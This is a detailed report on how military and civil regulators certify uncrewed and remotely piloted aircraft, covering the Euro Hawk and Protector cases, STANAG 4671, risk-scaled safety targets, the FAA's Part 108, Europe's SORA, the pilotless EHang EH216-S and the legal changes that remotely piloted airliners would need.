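If the evidence falls short, the MAA can issue a restricted certificate, as long as the aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. The Aviation Duty Holder, who is responsible for the safety of the flying, then has to accept any extra risk to life. This can be sensible, because the duty holder knows where the aircraft will fly and can keep it away from towns or ground it.

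Unlike a military approval, a civil type certificate has to show that a design is safe enough to be flown over any city by any airline, including ones the regulator has never dealt with.

A military approval is also tied to airspace. *Übungen mit Drohnen der Bundeswehr, der US-Armee und der NATO* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014), a German parliamentary paper, describes how Germany let Global Hawks, large American surveillance drones, cross the country. Officials decided each case separately, allowed no take-offs or landings, and held that these decisions created no general right.

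### How often large military drones crash

The US Air Force defines a Class A mishap as one that destroys an aircraft, kills or permanently disables someone, or costs more than about $2.5 million. Its MQ-9s have recently had roughly three per 100,000 flight hours, though the rate varies from year to year. Around 2012, the combined rate for the Air Force's large drones was about nine.

Airlines worldwide have roughly one accident per million flights. At about two and a half hours per flight, that is 0.04 per 100,000 hours, so the MQ-9's rate is about 75 times higher. The gap is wider per flight, since an MQ-9 flying 15-hour missions would have about 450 accidents per million flights.

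Neither ratio is exact. Most accidents happen near take-off and landing, so a rate per flight hour makes an aircraft that stays up all day look safer than it is. The two counts also use different thresholds for damage, and the Air Force leaves out drones that an enemy shot down. Most Class A mishaps to drones hurt nobody. The numbers show only that the rates differ by a factor somewhere in the tens to hundreds.

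### Why a higher loss rate can be acceptable

If an aircraft crashes three times in 100,000 hours and each crash kills everyone within 1,000 square metres (about four tennis courts), the number of deaths depends almost entirely on where it flies and whether anyone is aboard.

| Flight | People killed per crash | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over desert, 1 person per square kilometre | 0.001 | 33 million hours |
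| Drone over a city, 5,000 people per square kilometre | 5 | 6,700 hours |
| Airliner with 150 people aboard, over desert | 150 | 220 hours |

The aircraft is equally unreliable in every row of the table. Over the desert, it endangers strangers less than many ordinary activities do, so an official could reasonably approve it. The remaining danger is a collision with somebody else's aircraft, and segregated airspace removes most of that risk.

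A military approval can also weigh the cost of lost aircraft against the risk to crews. If a drone costs $30 million and about three are lost per 100,000 flight hours, the losses come to about $900 per flight hour. An air force may find that cheap for watching a defended border, where the alternative is to risk a crew. An airline gets no comparable benefit from accepting that crash rate, so the military's reason for approving the drone does not justify approving it under airliner safety standards.

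### Euro Hawk

In 2001 Germany began planning its own version of the Global Hawk, the Euro Hawk. Northrop Grumman, the American manufacturer, would supply the aircraft, and the European group EADS would supply sensors to pick up radio and radar signals. In 2007 the defence ministry signed a 430-million-euro contract to develop a first aircraft and planned to buy four more.

According to DW's *Chronicle* (2013), an EADS employee pointed out in 2004 that the drone would need an anti-collision system, especially for take-off and landing. It would cruise far above airliners but had to climb and descend through their airspace. Accounts differ on whether the ministry ordered such a system. Franz Josef Jung, the minister at the time of the contract, later recalled that the contract included one, but Bölinger (2013) reported in *Botched project* that the plan relied on a control centre on the ground.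 The aircraft never had an approved anti-collision system.

In 2009 military inspectors complained that the Euro Hawk's manufacturer had not provided approved design documents. Under pressure from the ministry, an inspector carried out enough tests for a temporary permit. The aircraft flew from California to Bavaria in July 2011, and its controllers lost contact with it for several minutes on the way. It could take off and land only in restricted airspace.

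Later that year the ministry learned that full certification would cost another 500 to 600 million euros. Documents were missing for about 120 components. According to FDP's *Euro Hawk*, a statement from a party in the governing coalition, the American partners either could not produce the papers or could not hand them over under US rules. Germany would have had to recreate the evidence itself.

Defence minister Thomas de Maizière cancelled the four production Euro Hawks in May 2013. AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* quotes his explanation to parliament: "Better an end with horror than a horror without end." Germany had spent 668 million euros by then.

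#### Was the estimate right?

EuroHawk GmbH, the joint company of Northrop Grumman and EADS Cassidian, called reports of excessive certification costs inaccurate and maintained that the whole system had performed "flawlessly and safely" in its test flights. Executives from both manufacturers told a parliamentary inquiry that the safety concerns were solvable and the cancellation unnecessary, according to sUAS News' *Euro Hawk surveillance drone panel hears Northrup Grumman and EADS-Cassidian* (2013).

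Nobody found out who was right, because the ministry stopped before doing the work. The companies wanted to sell four more aircraft, and a high estimate helped the minister justify cancelling them. Flawless test flights don't settle the question, because the dispute was about documents. Even Bernhard Gerwert, head of the EADS division that built the sensors, told AIN that a buyer needs full access to a system's data, and that only designing for certification from the start avoids "lengthy and costly post-certification".

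#### What the inquiry found

Angelika Bauch, a federal auditor, told the inquiry that financial controls had not worked and there had been no proper expert oversight. According to DefenceTalk's *German Auditor Criticizes Euro Hawk Drone Project Failings* (2013), she thought the ministry should have considered cancelling the project as early as 2009.

The Bundestag debated the inquiry's report in September 2013, three weeks before an election (*Plenarprotokoll 17/252*). Markus Grübel, of the governing Christian Democrats, stressed the auditors' finding that officials had naively overlooked or misjudged the certification risks before the contract. Joachim Spatz of the FDP added that 85% of the costs had been spent or committed before de Maizière took office in 2011. Rainer Arnold, a Social Democrat, replied that the minister had received at least six documents describing the problems. Both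 sides had a case, because earlier officials had signed the contract without settling how the aircraft would be certified, and later ministers let the project continue after the inspectors' complaints in 2009.

Grübel also put the price of the four aircraft at 600 million euros, so certifying them would have doubled the cost. The extra cost would have been about 120 million euros for each of five aircraft, counting the first.

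Germany next considered the Triton, a related drone built for the US Navy. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*, Northrop Grumman promised to release documents for the Triton that the US government had classified as secret for the Euro Hawk. In 2020 the ministry dropped the Triton as well and chose crewed business jets.

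Germany sought its own military approval to fly the Euro Hawk routinely in shared airspace, and never applied for a civil certificate. A close ally already flew the aircraft. If evidence could not be transferred from one NATO air force to another, a civil regulator would have had even less to work with.

### Protector

In January 2014 General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, began work on a new version, the MQ-9B, intended from the outset to meet NATO's airworthiness standard for drones, STANAG 4671. The UK's Military Aviation Authority issued a military type certificate for the Royal Air Force's version, the Protector, on 29 April 2025.

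General Atomics describes its work on the aircraft in *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025). Engineers built three test aircraft and added protection against lightning, fire and ice. They loaded a full-size airframe to its limits and put one through 120,000 simulated flight hours, three times its planned life. They developed the flight-critical software under DO-178C, the civil standard, and kept it separate from the mission software. The evidence ran to more than 140,000 pages.

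The company spent over $500 million in 11 years, about as much as Germany's estimate for certifying the Euro Hawk, although the company's figure includes developing the aircraft. Even so, designing an aircraft for certification does not seem to make certification cheap. It does mean that the company has the documents it needs and can share the cost among many buyers. Britain has ordered 16 aircraft, and Belgium, Canada, Poland, India, Taiwan and Japan's navy and coast guard have also placed orders. Spread over 100 aircraft, $500 million would be $5 million each.

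### What STANAG 4671 demands

The first edition of NATO's *STANAG 4671* adapts CS-23, Europe's rules for small aeroplanes, to drones. It keeps the CS-23 paragraph numbers, marks the paragraphs that do not apply, and adds chapters on the control link and the ground station. The standard is meant for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly fly in shared airspace.

The standard borrows the severity classes of civil certification, but the words mean different things:

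| Term | Airliner rules | STANAG 4671, first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Possible loss of the drone, with no death reasonably expected |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone |
| Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million hours or less | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million hours |
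| Limit for a catastrophic condition | About 1 in a billion hours | About 1 in a million hours |

NATO's catastrophic class is stricter than the airliner standard's in one way, because a single possible death is enough, but its probability limit is a thousand times looser. That limit matches the one in the FAA's older guidance for the smallest single-engined aeroplanes, and NATO lists that guidance among its sources. The limit is defensible for a drone, because many crashes that could kill someone will hit a field instead.

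Tightening the numbers would not be enough to make the standard suitable for passengers, because the rest of it assumes that nobody is aboard. A forced landing that wrecks the aircraft without hurting anyone on the ground is classed as only hazardous for a drone, but it could kill a cabin full of people. *Certified Category UAS*, by Australia's military aviation regulator DASA, describes reversing that assumption as impractical. DASA would expect anyone who wanted to carry passengers to start from a code for crewed aircraft and add requirements for remote control.

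The first edition also leaves out collision avoidance, the security of the control link, weapons, and any flight in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do, so governments have to cover these separately. DASA accepts the third edition as a sound basis but noted that, as of about 2021, too few designers had used the standard for it to have a proven safety record.

### What the Protector's certificate permits

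The certificate lets the Protector operate without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas, whereas the Euro Hawk was limited to restricted airspace. No other large drone had received such a certificate by complying with STANAG 4671. The RAF had hoped for it in 2024, and Janes (2023) reported that the aircraft could not operate as required across Britain until the certificate was issued.

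The military certificate does not make the Protector a civil aircraft. The MAA cannot bind the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's civil regulator, and the RAF remains the operator. An airline could not buy a Protector and carry freight or passengers under this certificate. Abroad, the Protector is still a state aircraft and needs the other country's permission. Even among NATO members that have adopted the standard, the agreement provides only that compliant drones "should have streamlined approval" for airworthiness.

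Military acceptance counts directly in one part of American law. The FAA can give a restricted type certificate to a design that the US armed forces have accepted and that has since been modified for a special purpose. Surplus Black Hawk helicopters fight forest fires under such certificates. But their operators may not carry passengers or cargo for hire, and they need special permission to fly over densely populated areas or near busy passenger airports. These limits restore much of the distance from the public that the military's judgement relied on, and the FAA accepts that judgement only with them in place.

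### Can military flying hours support a civil case?

A military certificate may not carry over to civil use, but military flying might produce evidence that helps with civil certification. Reliable Robotics, the company that tested traffic avoidance at Hollister, is trying this approach with its uncrewed Cessna Caravan. DroneXL (2026) reports that the US Defense Department has judged the system airworthy for military operations and that the Air Force has awarded a $17.4 million contract for it. Demonstrations were due to begin in 2026, followed by cargo flights in the Indo-Pacific. The company is aiming for an FAA certificate in 2028, and according to DroneXL, the Air Force's flight hours "feed directly into the FAA case".

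Flight hours cannot prove that catastrophic failures are rare enough, for the same statistical reason that testing cannot. Ten Caravans each flying 1,000 hours a year would log 30,000 hours in three years. Even with no catastrophic failures, that record would rule out only failure rates higher than about one in 10,000 hours.

Military hours are much more useful for measuring the failure rates of individual parts. If the control link failed once in 1,000 hours, 30,000 hours would contain about 30 failures, enough to measure the rate to within roughly a third either way. The same goes for radios, sensors and actuators. Months of routine flying also turn up situations missing from the hazard assessment, and do so better than any amount of analysis.

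As with software, service history counts only if the configuration stays the same and operators report every failure. But a military customer may want different radios or a software change before a deployment, and may classify the failure reports, as Germany learned with the Euro Hawk's documents. Island cargo flights also provide little evidence of how well an aircraft would avoid light aircraft near a busy American airport.

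Reliable Robotics has better prospects than most. The Caravan already has a civil type certificate and a long record as a cargo aeroplane, so the new evidence mainly concerns the automation. The company has also been building its case for the FAA from the start, work that chief executive Robert Rose has described as a "mountain of evidence". The Defense Department's approval has not reduced the evidence the FAA requires, though the department pays for some of the flying.

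None of this would help much in certifying an airliner. The Caravan is a single-engined aeroplane certified under the small-aeroplane rules, and flights with no one aboard cannot test how the automation handles a sick passenger or a cabin fire. An airliner's manufacturer could use the measured failure rates only for parts that both aircraft use in similar conditions.

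## What counts as equally safe when nobody is aboard

Nobody on board dies if an uncrewed Caravan crashes, so a civil regulator has to decide whether it may be less reliable than the same aeroplane with a pilot, and by how much. The usual standard is an equivalent level of safety, a finding that a design or operation departing from a rule is as safe as one that follows it.

This works well for small departures from a rule. If a manufacturer places an emergency exit slightly farther from the seats than the rule allows but makes it wider, engineers can ask whether as many passengers would get out in time. The change affects the same people the rule protects.

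Equivalent safety is harder to define for an aircraft with nobody aboard. Rules on seat belts, oxygen and exits lose their purpose. The people still at risk are those on the ground and in other aircraft, and airworthiness rules protect them mainly as a by-product of keeping the aeroplane in the air. A regulator therefore has to decide what the aircraft's safety should be equivalent to, and for whom.

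### Competing targets

The simplest approach is to apply the same failure target as for a crewed aircraft of the same size. For an aeroplane as heavy as a Caravan, FAA guidance limits each catastrophic condition to about one per 100 million flight hours. Engineers already know how to meet such a target, and an aircraft that meets it can fly anywhere. But regulators chose the number largely to protect the people on board, so it may be needlessly strict for an uncrewed aircraft that flies over unpopulated land.

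Another answer scales the target to the harm a crash would do. In 2009 EASA adopted a policy of comparing an uncrewed aircraft's crash energy with that of crewed types and starting from the code for the types it matched. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone that hits the ground at 80 knots carries four times the energy it would at 40. More recent methods also count the people underneath:

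deaths on the ground per hour = crashes per hour × area of each crash × people per unit of area

A regulator can also limit the total risk. The FAA does this for commercial space launches. Expected public casualties may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one person may not exceed 1 in a million. A fairly unreliable rocket can meet both limits if it flies out over the sea.

### One aircraft, several verdicts

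Suppose an uncrewed cargo aeroplane weighing four tonnes has ten failure conditions that would each bring it down, and each occurs once in a million hours, so the aeroplane would crash once in 100,000 hours. Assume, as for the military drone, that a crash kills everyone within 1,000 square metres, and that each aircraft flies 2,000 hours a year. The limits in the last four rows are one death on the ground per million hours, which Europe uses, and an invented cap of one death in ten years for the whole fleet.

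| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same target as a crewed aeroplane | Each condition occurs once in a million hours | Fails, 100 times over |
| Ground risk over farmland (10 people per square kilometre) | One death in 10 million hours | Passes, 10 times under |
| Ground risk over suburbs (2,000 people per square kilometre) | One death in 50,000 hours | Fails, 20 times over |
| Total risk, 200 aircraft over farmland | One death in 25 years | Passes |
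| Total risk, 5,000 aircraft over farmland | One death a year | Fails, 10 times over |

The aeroplane is the same in every row. Only the limit on total risk becomes harder to meet as the fleet grows, and it would stop a company from flying more aircraft even if each was as safe as before.

Averages can also hide who bears the risk. If an operator sent 500 of these flights a day along one valley at 150 knots, and crashes could fall anywhere in a strip one kilometre wide, a person who stayed in the strip would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being killed each year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk the public should have to tolerate, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further attention. The risk in the valley falls between the two, even though the flights easily pass the hourly test.

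A safety target scaled to the number of people below seems most sensible for an aircraft with nobody aboard, provided the regulator also limits the risk to any one person. The drawback is that approval then depends on the route.

None of this helps people in other aircraft. A drone that hits an airliner could kill everyone in it, however empty the land underneath.

### Why the allowance ends when passengers board

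If the aeroplane carries nine passengers over farmland, a crash kills nine people on average instead of a hundredth of a person. The rate rises from one death in 10 million hours to one in about 11,000. To bring it down to one in a million hours, the aeroplane would have to crash no more than once in nine million hours, 90 times less often than it does now.

The operator also loses the easiest ways of reducing risk once the aircraft carries passengers. Choosing an empty route doesn't protect them, and ending the flight early over a field is no longer an option. With 150 people aboard, the number on the ground hardly affects the total, which is one reason airliner targets are the same over a desert and over a city.

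The FAA made the same distinction in its *Type Certification of Certain Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), agreeing with a commenter that any drone carrying people should go through the same certification process as a crewed aircraft. It left the details to later policy or rulemaking.

### Section 21.17(b): proving a small drone by flying it

In 1987 the FAA added a procedure for unusual aircraft that have no airworthiness standards of their own. Under section 21.17(b) of its certification rules, the FAA picks suitable parts of the existing standards or writes criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety. It has certificated gliders and airships this way. The 2020 policy extended the procedure to drones with nobody aboard, although a drone that closely resembles an ordinary aeroplane or helicopter can still go through the ordinary rules.

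The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* sets out what the FAA requires of the Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone made by Wing. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them. Wing applied in September 2018, and the criteria took effect in February 2024.

The central requirement is durability and reliability testing. Wing has to fly the drone in all the conditions it is meant for, without any failure that makes it crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or land outside a planned site. The certificate then limits the drone to areas no more densely populated than the tests support. The FAA does not expect a fault tree or other analysis for this part.

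Testing can show that a small drone meets its safety target, though it cannot do so for an airliner. Suppose a falling drone hits anyone within five square metres and kills one in ten of the people it hits. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.0025 people on average. The drone could then crash once every 2,500 hours and cause an average of one death per million flight hours. Showing that crash rate with 95% confidence takes 7,500 hours without a crash, which 25 drones flying ten hours a day could complete in a month.

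The method does not scale up. The four-tonne aeroplane over suburbs would need about six million hours.

Wing must also deliberately cause likely failures and show how the drone responds, including failures of the control link, satellite navigation, the control station and critical flight-control parts that have no backup. Airliner rules forbid such parts, but here the FAA accepts them if the drone stays under control and within its area when one fails.

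The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that one failure should not reset the count of test hours to zero if the applicant has found and fixed the cause. The FAA replied that this would depend on how much redesign the fix needed. Its position is statistically sound, because a heavily modified drone is a different drone from the one that flew the earlier hours.

The Air Line Pilots Association, an American pilots' union, wanted a maximum failure rate for critical parts. The FAA considered a number too specific for the criteria and left such details to the means of compliance, which depends on the reliability level the applicant proposes. The public could therefore comment on the general criteria, but the company and the agency discuss and set the figure used to judge whether the drone is "equivalent". That is a weakness in a process meant to reassure people who have no say in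 the flight.

### Part 108: accepting the manufacturer's word

The proposed Part 108, which covers flights at or below 400 feet, would drop the type certificate for many drones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms), including its load. Drones could not carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary.

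Approval of the design would go roughly like this:

1. An industry body writes a technical standard, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance.
2. The manufacturer tests its drone against the standard and sets the drone's operating limits.
3. The manufacturer sends the FAA a declaration of compliance.
4. If the FAA accepts the declaration, operators may fly the drone within those limits.

The FAA would rely on the manufacturer's declaration instead of making its own finding on each design. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* adds that manufacturers would have to open their facilities and records to the agency and keep flight data for at least two years.

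The FAA has accepted similar statements from makers of light-sport aeroplanes since 2004, originally with the same 1,320-pound limit for most. Those aeroplanes carry people, but the FAA confined them largely to recreation and training, and a placard warns passengers that the aircraft does not meet the standard airworthiness requirements. So a declaration can be acceptable even with people aboard if they know this, whereas airline passengers expect somebody other than the manufacturer to have checked the aircraft.

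The proposal adjusts its demands to the number of people nearby. Pilot Institute, a training company, summarises the categories as follows:

| Category | People nearby | Main added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than a mile from any group of 10 or more | Stay 50 feet from people not involved |
| 2 | Within a mile of a group of 10 or more | No unlicensed radio links |
| 3 | Within a mile of a group of 25 or more | Coordinate flight plans with other drones in advance |
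| 4 | Within half a mile of a group of 100 or more | Operating certificate, with closer FAA oversight |
| 5 | Within half a mile of a group of 2,500 or more | Detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position |

Weight limits also get stricter closer to people. With a simple permit, a company could fly a 1,320-pound crop sprayer only in category 1, whereas a delivery drone could fly closer to people but could weigh no more than 55 pounds. These limits apply the scaled target, but they use weight in place of energy. The FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), from the advisory committee behind the proposal, has a separate section on kinetic energy.

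*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the FAA has confused the risk to people on the ground with the risk of a midair collision. Population density helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over nearly empty fields, where the proposal would rarely require drones to detect silent aircraft. The criticism is right, and it applies to any rule that treats a flight as safe enough because nobody is aboard and nobody is below. It also bears on the right-of-way dispute, since a drone with priority over a silent aircraft would often be unable to detect it.

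The final text of the Part 108 rule is not public. In *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for a helicopter trade association, Harrison (2026) said the central question was whether the rule would preserve an equivalent level of safety for those already using low-altitude airspace. The White House was still reviewing the rule when the legal deadline of 7 December passed, Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

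### Europe's specific and certified categories

The European Union sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. The open category covers small drones flown within sight under simple rules. In 2020, China asked the FAA to adopt the same three categories, and the agency replied that it might evaluate them in future rulemaking.

In the specific category, the operator assesses the risk of a particular operation and asks the national authority to approve it. The usual method, SORA, comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator scores the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the population below, and can lower the score with measures such as a parachute. A separate score covers the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores determine which of six levels the operation falls into, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the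 drone, the crew and the procedures.

The four-tonne aeroplane, with its 16-metre wingspan, would score 6 for ground risk over farmland and 8 over suburbs, before any reductions. The specific category stops at 7, so the method's cutoff falls between the same two rows as in the ground-risk test above. Even over farmland, the risk level is high enough for EASA to want a type certificate.

SORA also avoids the fault that CSIS found in Part 108. In the airspace with the highest collision risk, it requires the avoidance system to remove at least 90% of that risk, whether or not anyone lives underneath.

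In Europe, designs meant to carry people always belong in the certified category, whatever their ground score. So do large drones designed to fly over crowds and some that carry dangerous goods. In this category, the design needs a type certificate, the operator needs a certificate, and the remote pilot needs a licence where the rules require one. A remotely piloted airliner would therefore be certified without the allowances made for empty aircraft.

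### The EH216-S: passengers and no pilot

China has gone further than either. The EH216-S, made by EHang in Guangzhou, is an electric aircraft with 16 rotors and two seats. It has no pilot aboard, and staff on the ground supervise the flight. It weighs about 620 kilograms, slightly more than the largest drone Part 108 would allow.

EHang applied for a type certificate for its EH216-S in December 2020, and China's aviation authority, the CAAC, granted it on 12 October 2023. The *Type Certificate Data Sheet* covers the aircraft, its ground control station and the link between them together, much as ICAO now intends. The certification basis is a set of special conditions that the CAAC issued for this one design in February 2022. In ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System*, China offered these conditions to other countries as a reference for their own standards and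 described a certification strategy based on operational risk.

That approach suits an empty drone better than an occupied one. Restricting where the EH216-S flies protects the people below, but its two passengers are at risk on every route. The restrictions can still help them a little, for example by keeping flights short and away from other traffic. EASA, by comparison, plans to apply the airliner figure to air taxis over congested areas.

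The 16 rotors allow the aircraft to keep flying after some of them fail, but they would not protect it against a fault that affects all of them, such as a software error in their commands.

The CAAC has also limited the flights. According to a company statement in 50skyshades' *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S*, EHang initially accepted restrictions on the understanding that they would be lifted in stages. In 2025 the CAAC gave operating certificates to two companies, one in Guangzhou and one in Hefei. businessaviation.aero's *Ehang receives Air Operator Certificates for its EH216-S* describes these as the first for a pilotless passenger aircraft. They cover sightseeing inside fixed park boundaries, not travel between places.

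EHang's air taxi has type, production, airworthiness and operating certificates, but in September 2026 a manager at the company's Hefei branch still described more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights there as groundwork for future commercial operations, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the situation in China an "indefinite regulatory stall".

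By October the type had made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, according to Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026). If the flights averaged ten minutes and none was fatal, they would total nearly 17,000 hours, enough to rule out a fatal accident rate above about one in 5,600 hours. American private flying has a fatal accident about once in 100,000 hours. To show from flight records alone that the EH216-S is that safe, EHang would need about 1.8 million such flights without a death, and private flying is far more dangerous than airline flying.

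The certificate proves that a government can approve a pilotless passenger aircraft if it is willing to write the criteria itself, but it doesn't oblige any other country to accept those criteria. In a paper presented to ICAO's 2025 Assembly, China acknowledged that ICAO's existing standards do not fully cover such aircraft and asked for detailed guidance.

### The American demonstrations of 2026

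American companies flew further and in larger aircraft in 2026, but they kept to conditions in which the passenger problem doesn't arise.

Elroy Air's cargo flight in Louisiana showed that a manufacturer could agree with the authorities on the conditions for a remotely piloted flight and then complete it. The aircraft could harm only people outside it, and completing the flight did not earn its design a type certificate.

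Reliable Robotics, which also builds for the cargo market, took part with a demonstration at Albuquerque. Flights like this can expose practical problems with controllers, airport procedures and radio coverage, as the Hollister tests did with transponder signals, but they add little evidence about failure rates.

Air taxi developer Joby Aviation completed a coast-to-coast automated flight with a safety pilot aboard. A flight across a continent takes an automated system through changing weather and many air traffic control sectors, unlike repeated flights around one airfield. But the safety pilot was there to take over if the automation failed, a protection that an uncrewed airliner would not have.

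The most useful figure from a flight like Joby's is the number of times the pilot had to step in. If the crossing took 20 hours and the pilot never had to, the result would show with 95% confidence only that a pilot has to step in less than about once every seven hours.

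## What governments would have to do

A company can arrange a demonstration flight by agreeing on the conditions with one regulator, as Elroy Air did in Louisiana. Selling seats on a remotely piloted airliner would require legal changes and approvals that only national governments can provide.

| Step | Instrument and responsible body | Position in late 2026 | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification basis | Special conditions, then a permanent code (FAA, EASA) | One design at a time | A manufacturer can read in advance what a large design must meet |
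| Crew rules | Airline operating rules (FAA, European Union) | Two pilots required | The rules fix the number of remote pilots and how many aircraft each may control |
| See and avoid | Right-of-way rules (national regulators, ICAO) | Change pending only for low-flying drones | The law accepts tested equipment in place of a person's sight |
| Link, avoidance and AI standards | Acceptance as means of compliance (FAA, EASA) | Link and avoidance standards have gaps, and the AI standard is a draft | Accepted standards cover functions whose failure would be catastrophic |
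| Link providers | Approval and audits (national regulators) | ICAO guidance unfinished | A named authority audits each provider |
| Spectrum | International allocations (ITU members) and national licences | Bands allocated, sharing systems unfinished | A whole fleet has protected capacity on its routes |
| Liability | Treaties and statutes (parliaments) | No regime designed for remote control | Victims know whom to claim against, and insurance covers the claim |
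| Military evidence | Contracts, export licences and declassification (defence and foreign ministries) | Case by case | The civil regulator can examine and keep the evidence |

### New rules for the aircraft and crew

A certification basis for a remotely piloted airliner would probably start from Part 25 and add requirements for the ground station, the control link and automatic landing. One-off special conditions suit the first such design because the regulator learns from it, but the manufacturer has to spend heavily before it knows what they will be. Embraer waited nearly five years for proposed conditions on one automated manoeuvre.

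Governments would have to change more in the crew rules than the number of pilots. Part 121 also requires pilots on flight-deck duty to stay at their stations with their seat belts fastened. Two people in a control centre might satisfy the count, but the rule does not sensibly settle when they may hand over to colleagues or whether they may watch a second aircraft.

A government would have to put a measurable see-and-avoid requirement into law, such as a detection range and a maximum rate of missed aircraft. The "well clear" definition in DO-365 could serve as part of it. A government can also accept only part of a standard. For example, the FAA could accept the coming AI standard up to level C and still require something else for a learned function that finds the runway.

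### Link providers and frequencies

An American operator might use a satellite company from Luxembourg and a ground station in Canada to control a flight over Brazil, so governments have to agree on who audits the link. ICAO's drone panel set up a group to explain the division of responsibilities. According to Diotalevi, the group met 23 times in 14 weeks and wrote a concept document covering certification, approval and operation. It also found more areas where states need guidance, so ICAO will split its link manual into a technical volume and one on implementation, certification and oversight.

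In the United States, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 ordered the agency to create a process for approving outside companies that serve drone operators. The FAA's 2025 drone proposal includes Part 146, a set of rules for such companies, but these rules are designed for low-altitude traffic services, not for a satellite link to an airliner.

Governments allocate frequencies internationally at ITU conferences, with the next in 2027, and each then licenses users at home. ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* includes a task to coordinate the control link's spectrum needs between expert groups. In August 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted initial rules for drone control in the band from 5,030 to 5,091 megahertz. According to an ITU conference document, ICAO has not identified frequencies for payload data, as opposed to flight control. Cabin video on a remotely piloted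 airliner could fall into either category, since the pilot might need it to assess a fire or a sick passenger.

### Who pays after a crash

The Montreal Convention of 1999 already gives passengers on international flights some protection. An airline cannot contest its liability for a death or injury in an accident up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) per passenger. For damages above that amount, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. The treaty applies to carriage by "aircraft" and has no provision on where the pilot sits, so it probably covers remotely piloted flights.

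Remote control makes the "somebody else" defence more important. If an aircraft crashed after a link outage, the airline could blame the satellite company, which would have no contract with the passengers and might be based on another continent. A government could prevent this by making the airline liable for its link provider as it is for its own staff, and leaving the two companies to divide the cost between them. Airlines would object that they cannot control a satellite, but unlike passengers, they can choose the provider, buy a second link and insure themselves.

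The international treaty on liability to people on the ground is the Rome Convention of 1952, but the United States, Britain and Germany have not ratified it, so their national laws apply instead. In Britain the aircraft's owner generally has to pay without proof of negligence, whereas in much of the United States a victim has to prove fault. Establishing who was at fault would be harder when different companies supply the pilot, the link and the software.

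Manufacturers also lose a defence when they move from military to civil work. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that a supplier that follows the government's reasonably precise specifications, and warns of dangers it knows about, is often not liable for a design defect in military equipment. Airliner manufacturers design to their own specifications, so they don't have this defence. In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so claimants will no longer have to argue about whether a defective flight program is one.

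### Opening military evidence

A defence ministry can release failure reports and design records only if it has them and has the right to share them. It should secure those rights before signing the contract, as Germany learned from the Euro Hawk. For American equipment, the manufacturer may also need a State Department export licence before a foreign regulator can see the technical data.

The ministry could not reasonably release everything, because details of a drone's resistance to jamming would help an enemy. As a workable compromise, security-cleared civil engineers could inspect the sensitive files, and the ministry could release the rest, such as failure rates for pumps, radios and actuators. The regulator would still need enough records of its own to investigate an accident 20 years later.

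### ICAO's timetable

Once an ICAO standard becomes applicable, each member state must comply or notify ICAO under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention that its own rules differ. ICAO adopted its operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft, Part IV of Annex 6, in April 2024. *Notice Adoption of the first edition of Annex 6 Part IV* (2025), from Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF, gives their applicability date as 26 November 2026.

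According to IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), the commission, which reviews standards before ICAO's governing Council votes on them, then feared that the rules on air traffic management, detect and avoid, and the control link would not be ready in time. It first considered postponing the date to November 2028 and later settled on November 2030, a date by which it was highly confident that all the rules could apply together.

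The decision was up to the ICAO Council, which has 36 member states. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) scheduled the amendment for adoption on 27 March 2026. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) includes a draft position supporting the postponement. Neither document gives the outcome, and in April Diotalevi still described 2030 as a recommendation. The ICAO Council very probably agreed, because keeping the 2026 date would have started the operating rules years before the rules they depend on. November 2030 is therefore the date to plan for, not the 2026 date given in ICAO's training slides of June 2025.

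The 2021 airworthiness standards and the first link standards were also due to apply on 26 November 2026, according to Freight News and an ICAO working paper. That date probably still holds, because the Council's agenda for 27 March and the European list of amendments for the session include no change to either, and IFATCA mentions a delay only to the operating rules. If so, states would have international standards for certifying a remotely piloted freighter's design four years before the standard for its operator applies. The link standards make little practical difference yet because several chapters are empty.

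The 2030 date is only for governments to have their rules ready. The European position paper expects the operating standards to require an "extensive review" of Regulation 965/2012, the EU's airline operating rules. Fiji, by contrast, allowed two weeks for comments on its version.

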